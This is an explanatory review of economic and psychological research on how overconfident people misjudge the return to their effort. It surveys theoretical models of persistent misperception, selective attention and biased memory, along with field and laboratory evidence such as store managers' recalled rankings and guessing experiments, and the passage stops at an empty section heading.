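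Heidhues and colleagues make the same point using a person who must choose each of two effort levels infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The person's belief still converges to the same value, but the luck they infer at one or both of these levels no longer averages zero. A subtler test might look at how quickly the belief converges, but Heidhues and colleagues could not determine whether an overconfident person would pass it.

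### Why effort stops varying

Even people willing to revise their view of their own ability may not vary their effort enough to discover that their belief is wrong. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I* explains this with a model in which average output is a baseline plus a slope times effort, and the person has to learn both the baseline and the slope. An effort equal to the average of past efforts gives no information about the slope, so the person attributes any surprise to the baseline. An effort slightly different from that average gives a little information, so the estimated slope changes a little and the next effort hardly changes at all.

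The gap between current and past effort therefore tends to shrink. Chance surprises can widen it as well as narrow it, but a 50% increase followed by a 50% decrease leaves only 75% of the original gap. However long the person continues, they collect only a finite amount of information about the slope.

The paper illustrates this with 2,000 simulated advertisers. Average sales are 10 + 10x, where x is spending on advertising, and the cost is x²/2, so the best choice is x = 10. All the advertisers start with correct but uncertain estimates and differ only in their luck. After 5,000 periods, their estimates of the slope had almost stopped changing. By then, 56% overestimated their baseline sales and underestimated the return to advertising, and 44% did the opposite. An advertiser who believes the return is 8, for example, spends 8, sells 90 on average, and attributes 26 of those sales to the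 baseline instead of 10. If we interpret the baseline as ability, luck alone has made some advertisers overconfident and others underconfident.

Planning ahead does not solve the problem. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study people who value what an experiment would teach them. Once these people are fairly sure of their beliefs, they gain too little from further experiments to keep varying their effort as much as learning requires. For almost all true values, anyone who values the future even slightly less than the present ends up with a wrong estimate of the slope. They can foresee this and still be right not to experiment more. Kaji and colleagues note that the conclusion could change if people had data from elsewhere, were required to experiment, or faced conditions that varied naturally.

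### Evidence that looks useless

Varying effort helps people notice that their model is wrong only if they keep track of which effort produced which result. Suppose the overconfident person spends half their time at an effort of 0.618 and half at 1. The return that best fits all their results is then 0.646. They get 0.072 less than they expect at the lower effort and 0.063 more at the higher one, so their overall average is within 0.005 of what they expect. Someone who looks only at that average will see almost nothing wrong. A person who is sure of their ability needs only a few running totals to estimate the return, so they have little reason to look further.

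Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, develop a general theory of this kind of neglect. It builds on a 2014 paper by Schwartzstein, in which people's theories determine which variables they consider relevant. To rule out missing data as the cause, the newer theory lets people see what every possible action would have brought and look up any past result. They ignore evidence because they think it cannot improve their decisions. (The next section discusses evidence that people avoid because it is unflattering.)

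To define a stable error, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues take everything a person has noticed and compare its probability under the person's model with its probability under the correct one. The person discovers the error if what they notice eventually makes the correct model infinitely more likely than their own. The error is "attentionally stable" if a person can notice everything that seems useful under their own model and still not discover it.

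The main example is a patient who takes medicine for colds. Suppose half of all colds clear up quickly with or without the medicine, but the patient is sure that only 20% do so without it. The patient doesn't know how well the medicine works, so they keep track of the colds they treat and find that 50% clear up quickly. They credit the medicine with the difference of 30 percentage points. If a quick recovery is worth 10 to them and the medicine costs 2, they will keep buying it, because they value its expected benefit at 3. They would discover the error if they also tracked untreated colds, but they see no reason to do so.

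A patient who was unsure whether the untreated rate was 10% or 40% would have a reason to count. The result, 50%, would fit neither figure, so this patient could discover the error. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues find that mistaken certainty generally lasts longer than mistaken uncertainty, because people who are unsure look at more of the evidence. A more harmful error does not have this effect, because people judge the value of information by their own model and so may ignore evidence that would help them a great deal.

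This also explains how a less informed newcomer can notice what an experienced person misses. Suppose the newcomer shares the overconfident person's circumstances but does not know whether their ability is 2 or 3. The experienced person rightly rules out 3 and sees nothing more to learn about ability. The newcomer sorts the results by effort to decide between 2 and 3. If ability is 2, the results at the two effort levels imply returns of 0.618 and 0.667. If it is 3, they imply 0.447 and 0.5. Neither ability gives the same return at both effort levels, so both must be wrong.

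Some evidence suggests that people can look directly at something unexpected without noticing it. In a 2013 study by Drew and colleagues, many experienced radiologists searching lung scans for nodules missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule, even though eye-tracking showed that they had looked directly at it. A mismatch that appears only in averages over many results should be even easier to miss. Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also cite Indonesian seaweed farmers, discussed in a later section, and a bagel seller who chose sensible quantities but set prices too low or too high. Steven Levitt, the economist who studied the seller, blamed limited feedback. But he found the mistake in the seller's own records, which suggests that the seller had the data and did not use them.

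The theory makes attention more selective than it really is. The paper acknowledges that people notice some things they have no use for. For example, a man with an endless supply of a useless hair tonic may notice that he is still bald.

### Competition from another model

People may also abandon a wrong model because they know of a better one. *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies a person who uses one model but can switch to a rival. After every result, the person calculates the Bayes factor, the probability of all the results so far under the rival divided by their probability under the current model. Each probability is an average over the model's hypotheses, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was at the start. The person switches when the Bayes factor passes a threshold, such as 20, and can later switch back in the same way.

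Suppose the overconfident person's rival model is the exact truth, an ability of 1 and a return of 1. As long as effort stays at 0.618, the truth and the belief in a return of 0.618 predict the same results. The Bayes factor in favor of the truth therefore can't exceed 1/w, where w is the initial weight on a return of 0.618 in the overconfident model. If w is 0.5, the Bayes factor never exceeds 2, and the person keeps the wrong model forever. If w is 0.01, it approaches 100 as the results rule out the model's other hypotheses, and the person switches to the truth.

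Ba proves that a wrong model can persist against every possible rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium in which a person who used only that model might settle permanently. The person must also start with beliefs concentrated near that equilibrium, because with vaguer beliefs, some rival would always displace the model. A later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, adds that a simple wrong model with firmly held beliefs can be more robust than a complex correct one, because the complex model spreads its initial weight over many hypotheses and the true one may start with very little.

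A worker who mistakes a progressive tax for a proportional one can notice the error when their income varies. Under their model, the higher rate in good years can only be chance, whereas a rival model with a progressive tax predicts which years will have the higher rate. Each tax bill adds to the rival model's advantage on average, so the Bayes factor in its favor grows without limit and the worker eventually switches to it.

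The person in Ba's theory never experiments to find out which model is better. Considering more rival models is not always safer, because with an unlimited number of them, one may fit chance patterns so well that the person abandons even a correct model.

### Competition for higher payoffs

A model can also become less common because the people who use it earn less. Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist*, start with a population in a Berk–Nash equilibrium and let a few people consider additional hypotheses. These people choose the hypotheses that best fit the existing data and act on them. If they then earn more than the others, their model spreads.

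When the new hypotheses are close to the old ones, the old model becomes less common if and only if every action that the change in belief might lead to has a higher true payoff. A uniformly strict equilibrium always survives small changes in the hypotheses, because the best action stays the same. Suppose effort comes in steps of 0.1 and everyone believes their ability is 2. They settle at an effort of 0.6 and infer a return of 0.615. Someone who allows for an ability of 1.95 infers a return of 0.627, which is closer to the truth, but still chooses an effort of 0.6 and so gets no higher payoff than the others.

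A larger change to the model can succeed even when a small one fails. Suppose workers with varying incomes believe that a tax is proportional, and one of them begins to allow for a fixed part. As an earlier section showed, that worker then chooses the best level of effort. The worker therefore earns more than the others, and the new model spreads.

Dropping one false assumption can also make people overshoot the best action. Similarly, in Bénabou and Tirole's account of willpower, a person's overconfidence can offset an exaggerated sense of how burdensome effort is. Someone who corrected only the overconfidence would earn less, so the more accurate belief would not spread.

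*Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) applies this payoff test to situations where people's earnings also depend on what others do. A wrong model might then survive because of its effect on other people. For example, two slightly overconfident engineers might each benefit from the other's extra work.

### People who suspect their own model

Esponda and Pouzo point out that people in the standard theory of Berk–Nash equilibrium never consider that their whole model might be wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) notes that only the outside analyst considers this possibility. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies people who do suspect that all their hypotheses are false, and who grow more suspicious when those hypotheses explain the results badly.

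Suspicion makes people cautious. In the earlier example of giving up, low effort pays 1 for certain, and high effort pays 3 with a probability of 0.6, or 1.8 on average. A suspicious person imagines that the real chance of success is some other number p, and values high effort at the lowest possible value of

3p + (1/λ) × [p ln(p/0.6) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.4)].

The term in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the imagined chance and the model's. It stops the person from giving too much weight to far-fetched fears, and λ measures how suspicious they are. If λ is 0.5, high effort is worth 1.26 to them, so they choose it. If λ is 1, it is worth only 0.84, so they choose low effort even though the model is right.

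What happens in the long run depends on how people judge their model's failures. Lanzani distinguishes three types:

- Lenient people put too much down to chance. If their behaviour settles, it does so at an ordinary Berk–Nash equilibrium, so the error survives as if they had never suspected anything.
- Demanding people treat a few early failures as seriously as a long series of them. With a wrong model, they end up choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which in this example is low effort.
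- Statistically sophisticated people use a likelihood-ratio test, so their suspicion depends on how badly even their best hypotheses fit.

Even an overconfident person of the sophisticated type does not discover the mistake, because the wrong model fits perfectly at an effort of 0.618. Suspicion fades and effort stays at that level. The worker with a varying income remains somewhat suspicious, because a proportional tax never fully explains the tax bills. This suspicion makes extra income look less attractive and lowers effort from 0.833 towards the best level of 0.714, although the worker still has the wrong model. Lanzani suggests that such caution could explain why fewer people in Rees-Jones and Taubinsky's data acted on the proportional view of taxes than held it.

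Caution helps this worker because they were working too hard. The salesperson in the earlier example, who mistook the average commission for the return to extra effort, was already working too little. Caution would probably lower their effort further.

A sophisticated person's behaviour may also never settle. Lanzani applies the theory to central banks that alternate between cautious and aggressive monetary policy. A bank's model fits the results of cautious policy well, so officials come to trust the model and switch to aggressive policy. The model fits those results badly, so they return to caution. Someone with a wrong model of their own work could alternate between modest and ambitious effort in the same way.

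## Do people protect the belief that causes the error?

In the 2018 model of misguided learning, the overconfident person is certain of their ability, so no result can change their mind about it. Few people are that certain, and many get regular feedback on their ability. If they followed the evidence, we would expect most of them to discover eventually that they had overrated themselves, and to stop blaming the return to effort for their disappointing results.

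Some people keep a wrong belief about the return to their effort because their results are ambiguous, and better data would correct it. Others may keep the belief because they like it or find it useful. Better data may not help them, because they may ignore or forget feedback that contradicts the belief.

### Taking credit and placing blame

Psychologists call the habit of crediting oneself with successes and blaming circumstances for failures self-serving attribution. In *It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation*, Hestermann and Le Yaouanq (2019) show that Bayes' rule produces the same pattern in anyone who starts with too high an opinion of themselves, so it need not come from vanity. (The paper appeared in 2021 as *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases*.) In their model, a person repeatedly succeeds or fails at a task, and the chance of success depends on fixed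 ability and on circumstances, such as the fairness of an examiner. Unlike the person in the 2018 model, this person gives some probability to every level of ability.

Suppose ability is either high or low and circumstances are either good or bad. The chance of success is 80% if ability is high and circumstances are good, 50% if only one of these is true, and 20% if neither is. Two people start by thinking good and bad circumstances are equally likely, but they differ in how sure they are of their ability.

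| Initial belief | Probability of good circumstances after a success | Probability of good circumstances after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of high ability | 62% | 30% |
| 10% sure of high ability | 70% | 38% |

The confident person gives circumstances less credit for success and more blame for failure than the less confident person does, although both reason correctly from their starting beliefs. This pattern alone therefore does not show that anyone is protecting their self-image. In *Political Self-Serving Bias and Redistribution*, Deffains, Espinosa and Thöni (2015) randomly gave participants an easy or a hard task without telling them which. Those who succeeded tended to credit themselves and asked for less redistribution of the earnings. But someone who does well on a task of unknown difficulty has some reason to think better of their ability, so ordinary updating could explain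 part of this result.

These attributions can also affect beliefs about effort. In some versions of the model, where circumstances determine how much skill matters, overconfident people who mostly fail come to underestimate the return to investing in their skills, while those who mostly succeed overestimate it.

### When a change of circumstances helps

A long record of results cannot separate ability from circumstances if the circumstances stay the same. In the example, a person of low ability in good circumstances and a person of high ability in bad circumstances both succeed half the time, so someone who starts out 90% sure that their ability is high will still be 90% sure after a thousand results.

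But this person expects to succeed 62% of the time elsewhere, so they leave. Each move has an even chance of taking them into bad circumstances, where they succeed only 20% of the time. Only someone of low ability can have a success rate that low, so they eventually learn that their ability is low. Knowing this, they stay the next time they find a place where they succeed half the time.

An underconfident person may never leave bad circumstances. Suppose someone has high ability, works in bad circumstances and is only 10% sure of their ability. They succeed 50% of the time and expect to succeed only 38% of the time elsewhere, so they stay, although they could reach 80% in good circumstances. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq conclude that underconfidence does more lasting harm than overconfidence. The 2018 model, in which the person stays in one environment and adjusts their effort, implies the opposite.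 If an employer regularly moves people between jobs, whether or not they want to move, both errors disappear in the long run.

Overconfident people may not really leave so readily. In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) studied feedback that depended on two people's abilities at once. According to the University of Portsmouth's summary, *New study shows how we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), 426 students took a quiz, received feedback on their team's performance, and judged both themselves and their partner. Later they could swap their partner for a randomly chosen one.

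Students with a human partner gave good news more weight than bad when judging both themselves and their partner, instead of blaming the partner for poor results. They were then slow to switch partners, even when a new one might have been better. Overconfident people may therefore be too content with their team and miss the change of circumstances that would have corrected their overconfidence. Gerhards suggests that employers reshuffle teams from time to time.

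In a follow-up experiment, a random quantity replaced the partner, and students gave good and bad news equal weight. If students had only found it hard to separate two causes, they should have had the same trouble with the random quantity. The difference therefore points to a motive, although a human partner also evokes feelings about other people that have little to do with one's own ability.

Both causes may be present in the same person. *Blaming Luck, Claiming Skill* describes a hand–eye coordination task in which rewards depended on either skill or chance. Participants credited their successes to ability and blamed their failures on chance. According to a computer model of their choices, this came partly from a distorted view of their ability and partly from a separate bias towards the positive. Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, likewise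 conclude that errors of reasoning and motives often work together, although researchers have usually treated them as competing explanations.

### Store managers and their rankings

People can also keep a high opinion of themselves by forgetting what contradicts it. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, looked for this among the managers of a chain of food and drink stores. Few employees get clearer feedback than these managers. Every quarter, the firm ranks them on profits, sales growth, customer service and a superior's assessment, and each manager receives the full ranking and discusses it with a superior. The firm also bases bonuses on the ranking. The median bonus is about 36% of quarterly base pay for managers in the top fifth and 13% for those in the bottom fifth.

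In late 2015, the researchers asked 239 managers to predict which fifth of that quarter's ranking they would finish in, and offered about $22 for a correct answer. They compared the answers with a statistical forecast based on eight earlier quarters. Among the 77 managers with long enough records, 48% predicted a better result than the forecast and 21% a worse one. Managers with more than two years' experience were no more realistic than newer ones.

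The researchers also asked the managers to recall their second-quarter rank, which they had learned roughly two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the truth. Of the managers, 56% recalled a rank more than ten places better than their actual one, and 24% recalled one more than ten places worse. The average error was more than 30 places in the managers' favor, in a chain of about 300 stores.

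The managers with the best ranks remembered them accurately. Managers who did well in the second quarter tended to have more accurate recall even after Huffman and colleagues controlled for their results in other quarters, which suggests the pattern isn't just a matter of better managers having better memories. Managers also remembered one bonus measure more accurately than the others. That measure depended partly on the results of neighbouring stores, so the finding fits the idea that people distort what reflects on them personally.

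Managers with flattering memories were more likely to make overconfident predictions. Their predictions followed the rank they remembered about twice as closely as their actual rank. But the confidence may have caused the memories, since managers who think highly of themselves may guess a high rank when they have forgotten the real one. Huffman and colleagues describe an experiment by Zimmermann (2020) in which people remembered feedback on a test of cognitive ability accurately just after they received it but not a month later, so they had the information before they lost it.

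Investors show a similar pattern. In *Investor memory of past performance is positively biased and predicts overconfidence*, investors recalled the returns on their most important recent trades and then looked up the real figures. They remembered their returns as higher than they were, because they forgot losses and distorted what they did remember. Investors with larger memory errors were more confident and traded more often.

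Overconfidence did not visibly harm the store managers' results, but overconfident managers hired fewer assistant managers and, in an experiment on delegation, gave employees less discretion. They resemble the manager in the earlier example who gave a subordinate too little freedom, but without the heavy losses that the model predicts when mismatches are very harmful.

### Could the managers have been right?

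In 2011, Benoît and Dubra objected to much of the evidence for overconfidence by showing that most people can rate themselves above average without making any mistake. Suppose half of all workers are good and half are bad, and all of them take a test that good workers always pass and bad workers pass 60% of the time. Then 80% of workers pass, and 50 of every 80 who pass are good. Each worker who passes therefore has a 62.5% chance of being good, so 80% of workers correctly conclude that they are probably in the better half.

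Nobody in this example is overconfident. Those who fail know that they are bad, so the average probability workers give to being good is 0.8 × 62.5%, or 50%, which is the true share of good workers. To detect overconfidence, a researcher therefore has to ask people how likely they think each outcome is, or know what evidence they have seen, rather than just count those who think they are probably above average.

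The objection applies to the store managers' raw answers, because Huffman and colleagues asked them only which fifth they were most likely to finish in. A third of managers expected to finish in the top fifth, and 47% predicted a better result than they achieved. A test that uses only predictions and outcomes could not rule out unbiased updating among the managers. The same test had ruled it out for a group of truck drivers, whose errors were more extreme. Of the drivers who scored in the bottom fifth on a numeracy test, 95% had expected to reach at least the middle fifth.

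For the managers, the researchers also had the past rankings, the main evidence the managers themselves had seen. To test whether additional private information could explain the optimism, they used a statistical model to find whatever private signals best fitted the predictions. These signals explained little of the optimism. Relative to the model, 43% of managers were still overconfident and 25% underconfident. If people update correctly, private signals can do little to push many of them in the same direction when the public evidence is strong.

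A model in which managers update on distorted memories fit much better, and the researchers could not reject it. In this model, an estimated 40% of managers take their flattering memories at face value, 31% distort their memories but allow for it, and 29% remember accurately. These shares depend on the model's assumptions. A more flexible model usually fits better, but less flexible versions also came closer to the managers' predictions than the models without biased memory did.

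Benoît and Dubra's point is a reason to distrust simple surveys, but it doesn't prove that people judge themselves correctly. In 2015, they and Moore published one of several studies that found overconfidence using methods designed to rule out explanations that don't involve bias.

### What selective memory does in the long run

In *Selective-Memory Equilibrium*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2024) model people who remember some experiences more readily than others, but update their beliefs as if the experiences they remember were the only ones that had happened. If their behaviour settles, it settles at a selective-memory equilibrium, where they choose the best action given the belief that best fits the results they remember.

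*Selective Memory* (Fudenberg, 2024) illustrates the problem with a test that a person takes repeatedly. Suppose the true chance of passing is 50%, and the person remembers every pass but only half of the failures. After 100 tests, they remember 50 passes and 25 failures, so they estimate their chance of passing at 67%. After 1,000 tests, they remember 500 passes and 250 failures, and their estimate is still 67%.

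Selective memory weakens the earlier argument that false optimism corrects itself. In the example of giving up, the true chance of success is 20%, but someone who remembers every success and only a third of the failures will estimate it at 43%. They expect a return of 1.29 from high effort, which is more than the certain 1 from low effort. So they keep choosing high effort, although its true expected return is 0.6.

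In the effort model, flattering memories can keep effort closer to its best level. The person who believes their ability is 2 when it is 1 cuts their effort because output falls short of what they expected. If they remember every result as 1 higher than it was, they see no shortfall and effort stays at its best level. If they remember results as 0.5 higher, effort settles at 0.82, compared with 0.62 when they remember accurately. An employer who showed this person accurate records without changing their view of their own ability could therefore cause them to work less.

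### Beliefs that help people work

Overrating the return to effort can help a person with weak self-control, as overconfidence does in Bénabou and Tirole's argument. For example, students may study less than they would like because of present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, and overrating the return to studying can offset this.

Bönisch, König and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs as a Means of Self-Control?*, model this as a division within one person. A "doer" decides how much to study and has a present bias. A "planner" has none, and can unconsciously shift the doer's belief about the return to effort, at a mental cost that grows with the distance from the truth. If the undistorted belief is R, the planner chooses

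believed return = R × [1 + ((1 − β)/β) × κ²/(κ² + γ)].

Here β is the weight the doer gives to anything in the future, with 1 meaning no present bias, and γ measures how hard it is to deceive oneself. The term κ is the effort the doer makes per unit of believed return. It rises as the exam and its reward get closer, and is zero after the exam.

Suppose R = 1, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, and the person values each period at 90% of the one before. In the last period before the exam, κ is 0.63. The planner raises the believed return to 1.19, and effort rises from 0.63 to 0.75. The planner would prefer an effort of 0.9, but reaching it would take more self-deception than is worthwhile. After the exam, the belief returns to 1.

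Bönisch and colleagues tested this by surveying first-year microeconomics students in Berlin six times during the winter of 2015–16. From the second survey on, they asked students what percentage score they would expect if they studied for 20 hours in the last two weeks before the exam, and if they studied for 40. The difference between the two answers is the student's believed return to the extra 20 hours. Everyone attended the same course, but some took the exam in February and others seven weeks later, so each group served as a comparison for the other.

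Students about to take the exam estimated the return to be about 3 percentage points (around 20%) higher than the comparison group did, whose average was about 15 points. After the exam, their estimates fell by about the same amount relative to the comparison group. Students with less self-control, judged by how far they fell short of the hours they had predicted, tended to show a larger rise before the exam.

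The evidence is suggestive but limited. Of the 214 students who started, only 84 completed every survey and took the exam on the date they had registered for, and only 24 of those were in the later group. The rise before the exam was not clear in either group alone. Students also chose their own exam dates, although the two groups were similar in the characteristics the researchers measured. The fall after the exam might also be an excuse, with students who had studied too little telling themselves that more work would not have helped.

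The survey also cannot show how much the extra 20 hours would really have added to anyone's score. It shows that students' beliefs about the return rise and fall with how useful those beliefs are, which should not happen if students simply follow the evidence. If the model is right, students benefit from the error, and correcting it could leave them studying less. The error also runs in the opposite direction to the one in the 2018 model.

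### Misreading one's own motives

The same weakness can lower a person's estimate of the return to their effort if they do not know they have it. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, study people who underestimate a flaw in their own motives and never revise that view. They remember what they did but not all their reasons, so they later explain their behaviour by the motives they think they had.

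A person exercises today for benefits that come later. Effort again costs e²/2. The benefit per unit of effort is the average of a general benefit, whose true value is 1, and a signal that varies around 1 from day to day. If the person gave later benefits their full weight, effort would average 1. The actual weight is 0.7, but the person believes it is 1.

If they knew the true general benefit, their effort would average 0.7. Looking back, they reason that someone as patient as they are would have exercised so little only if exercise did them little good. They lower their estimate of the benefit and exercise less, which they take as further evidence that exercise is not worth much. The estimate settles at 0.54. Average effort is then 0.7 × (1 + 0.54)/2, which is also 0.54, the effort a patient person with that belief would choose.

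Heidhues and colleagues call this a self-observation equilibrium. They prove that whenever the general benefit and the daily signal affect the best action in the same direction, a flattering view of one's motives makes behaviour worse by the person's own standards. In the example, someone who admitted to the weight of 0.7 would learn the true benefit and exercise more.

The person now predicts their own behaviour correctly, so they appear to know themselves well. The mistake shows only when their circumstances change. For example, if someone offers them a later reward of 0.5 for each unit of exercise, they expect to do 0.5 more but do only 0.35 more. Heidhues and colleagues see signs of this in a 2022 study of payday loans by Allcott and colleagues, in which experienced borrowers misjudged how they would respond to a new incentive. But Heidhues and colleagues say that no study has directly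 tested whether people who predict their own behaviour well may still be wrong about their motives.

The Berlin students showed no lasting decline of this kind. On average, they estimated the return at 16.9 points when first asked and 16.6 in the last survey, after both exams. But one semester is a short time, and students who had misread their own motives for years might have started with an estimate that was already too low.

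### Wanting a belief or lacking data

The clearest way to tell whether people are protecting a belief or just lack data is to give them the same information and change only how much they want the belief to be true. Bönisch and colleagues describe such an experiment by Lobeck (2022). Participants did a tedious task and received an unreliable hint about whether their pay depended on their effort or on chance. All of them would have to repeat the task, but only some knew this when they stated their beliefs. Those who knew were more convinced that effort paid, which missing data cannot explain because both groups received the same information. They apparently took discouraging hints less seriously.

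A related test is whether people accept free information. In an experiment by Huck, Szech and Wenner (2018), participants could find out whether their pay per piece of work was high or low, and a third chose not to. People who did not know the rate worked about as hard as people who knew it was high. But the experiment did not measure beliefs, so we can't be sure that those who avoided the information had convinced themselves to expect the high rate.

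UniDistance's *The evolution and economic consequences of overconfidence* summarises a study in which researchers made an outcome related to an intelligence test more important to people's self-image. People became more optimistic about it as a result. Those who received bad news played down how much the outcome mattered to them.

Results are less consistent in experiments that measure how people react to news as soon as they hear it. Some find that people respond more strongly to good news about themselves than to bad news, and others do not. If Zimmermann's result is typical, such experiments may often end too early to detect the distortion, which appeared in that study only after people had a month to forget.

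## What do laboratory experiments show?

In the 2018 model of misguided learning, overconfident people misjudge the return to effort, and acting on that misjudgement makes it worse. In practice, the error might not grow, for example if people soon start to doubt their ability or if changing their effort barely affects their results.

In ordinary life we seldom know a person's true ability or the return to their effort, so we can't easily tell whether they have misjudged either. In an experiment, the researcher can measure ability and set the return to effort. The researcher can also decide whether people see the results of their own choices or of a choice fixed in advance, and can compare the two cases to measure how much acting on a wrong belief adds to the error.

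### Guessing a hidden number

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, tested both parts of the model on 171 men, mostly students, at the University of Bonn. They invited only men because earlier research had found men to be more overconfident than women. The participants took a ten-minute intelligence test, and their rank on it served as their ability. A week later they came back to guess whole numbers between −10 and 10 that a computer had drawn for them. Each participant had four guesses at a number, and after a guess he saw his payoff,

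20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × |guess − number|),

plus a small random amount. Rank here is the share of participants who scored no higher than he did, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The formula works like the earlier example of the manager who decides how much freedom to give a subordinate, with the hidden number replacing the subordinate's motivation. A higher number raises the payoff whatever the participant guesses, and he earns most by guessing it exactly. A poor payoff can therefore mean that the number is low, that his guess is far off, or that he ranks lower than he thinks.

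Participants did not know their rank. To measure what they thought it was, Götte and Kozakiewicz offered them 20 choices between a lottery with a known chance of winning 5 euros and a contest that paid 5 euros if they had outscored a randomly chosen participant. Someone who prefers the contest until the lottery's chance passes 60% thinks he did better than about 60% of the others.

Participants also received tables of the payoff for every combination of guess, rank and number, so they did not have to do algebra. In an example from the 2024 online appendix by Götte and Kozakiewicz, a participant's true rank is 47.5%, he believes it is between 55% and 60%, and the number is −1. He first guesses 0, as the instructions advise, and gets about 29.7. In the table for that guess, the closest payoff in the row for his believed rank is in the column for −3, so he guesses −3. He now expects 30.8 and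 gets 29.3. He uses the table for a guess of −3 to choose −4, and then the next table to choose −5.

Of the 171 men, 79 overrated their rank, by 29 percentage points on average, and 79 underrated it, by 20 points. The other 13 placed themselves correctly. The table below shows how far the average guess was from the number, relative to the first guess. In half of the rounds, the payoff shown after the second and third guesses still came from the first guess. Participants knew this, so they knew they were getting no new information.

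| Participants | Feedback | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | On every guess | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident | On the first guess only | −3.4 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Underconfident | On every guess | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Underconfident | On the first guess only | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Correct about their rank | On every guess | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Overconfident men's guesses got worse as they received more feedback. By the fourth guess they were 1.8 further below the number than in the rounds without new information. Underconfident men overshot at first, but feedback on their later guesses brought them about halfway back. Both patterns match the theory. The overconfident men's error grew by more between the second and fourth guesses than chance would explain, although the last step, from −4.2 to −4.5, could be due to chance.

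However, the overconfident men's guesses were already 3.7 too low after a single payoff, before they had acted on any wrong belief. This first misreading accounts for about four fifths of their final error. Men who overrated themselves more also misjudged the number more, with ten extra percentage points of overconfidence lowering later guesses by another 0.7 or 0.8.

### Why the error was smaller than predicted

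The overconfident men's errors were about 40% smaller than they would have been if the men had never changed their beliefs about their rank. People in the 2018 model never change these beliefs, but the participants could use any row of the tables. When Götte and Kozakiewicz measured beliefs again at the end, the average overestimate had fallen from 29 points to about 17. They also used the second guess in each round to infer what the participant believed about his rank at that point. The model explained 73.5% of the variation in the third and fourth guesses with these updated beliefs, compared with 52.3% with the initial beliefs.

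Participants could discover their mistake in two ways that are not available to the person in the 2018 model. The first way was to compare payoffs using the tables. The man in the example infers −3 from his first payoff and −4 from his second, although the number has not changed and the random amounts are too small to explain the difference. The two payoffs give the same number only in his true row. The second way was to compare rounds. Participants played six, each with a new number, and Götte and Kozakiewicz had told them that the numbers added up to zero across the group in every round. Someone who keeps concluding that he has drawn a low number therefore has reason to suspect that he is wrong about his rank.

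Few people made full use of these clues. Almost 80% of the overconfident men were still overconfident at the end, and only 18% had worked out their correct rank. The experiment shows that people can misjudge an unknown quantity even when their own results contain evidence that they are wrong, as the theory of selective attention discussed earlier predicts.

The task differs from ordinary work in other ways. Participants chose a number instead of deciding how hard to work, and the instructions asked them to find the number but did not mention learning their rank. Götte and Kozakiewicz chose this wording because a trader, for example, mainly tries to learn about the market, not their own skill. Participants who were trying to learn both the number and their rank might have made a smaller error.

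### When the score belongs to somebody else

A year later, Götte and Kozakiewicz repeated the experiment with 155 men whose payoffs depended on another participant's rank instead of their own. They matched each man with someone who had reported the same beliefs about himself, and asked him to judge that person's rank before he started guessing.

Men who overrated the other person made the same kind of mistake, but a smaller one. Their fourth guess was on average 1.1 closer to the number than that of men who overrated themselves, and the gap was about 1.6 after adjusting for differences in rank and initial bias. They also changed their minds more readily. By the end, 27% of them had the other person's rank right, while 18% of the men who overrated themselves had their own rank right. The pattern was reversed among those who started too low, as 30% of those who underrated themselves ended with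 the right rank, compared with 18% of those who underrated the other person.

A wish to think well of oneself would explain both differences, since people gave up an unflattering belief about themselves more easily than a flattering one. But the error persisted even when people had no self-image to protect, so a fixed wrong belief seems enough to produce it. This comparison is weaker evidence than the one between the two kinds of feedback, because the two groups took part a year apart and were not randomly assigned. They were similar, though, in average rank and in how far they misjudged themselves.

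### A thousand periods with the effort formula

Four guesses leave little time for anyone's beliefs to settle. Özyılmaz (2023), in *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, gave 128 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, feedback from 1,000 periods, and used the formula from the first section:

profit = (a + e)φ − e²/2.

Here a is the participant's ability, e is the amount they invest in a project, and φ is the project's quality, which represents the return to effort. Quality and investment both range from 0 to 100, and the best investment equals the quality. Ability was 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, depending on which fifth of a comparison group the participant's score on a ten-question intelligence test fell into.

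Participants learned only whether their profit had beaten the company's expectations, which was more likely when profit was higher. They made 28 decisions, and each of the last nine applied to 100 periods.

Özyılmaz did many of the calculations for participants. A "Statistician's Report" used all the results so far to show how good the project probably was for each of the five levels of ability. Participants entered how likely they thought each level was, and a calculator worked out the best investment. They didn't have to use the calculator's result, but if they did, only a wrong belief about their own ability could lead them to choose the wrong investment.

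Özyılmaz counted people as overconfident only if they assigned zero probability to their true ability level and to every level below it. This is stricter than the Bonn definition, which included anyone who placed themselves too high, but it matches the 2018 model more closely. Of the 128 people, 42 met Özyılmaz's definition.

These 42 people started by investing slightly too much. By the middle of the experiment they were investing about 10 points less, relative to the best level, than the other participants, who stayed close to the best level throughout. This gap remained at the end. The best investment for the overconfident group averaged 53. If they had updated by Bayes' rule and never revised their view of themselves, they would have ended at about 36, but they invested about 42. Their error was therefore about a third smaller than the theory implies, which is close to the figure in Bonn.

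### Did their own choices add to the error?

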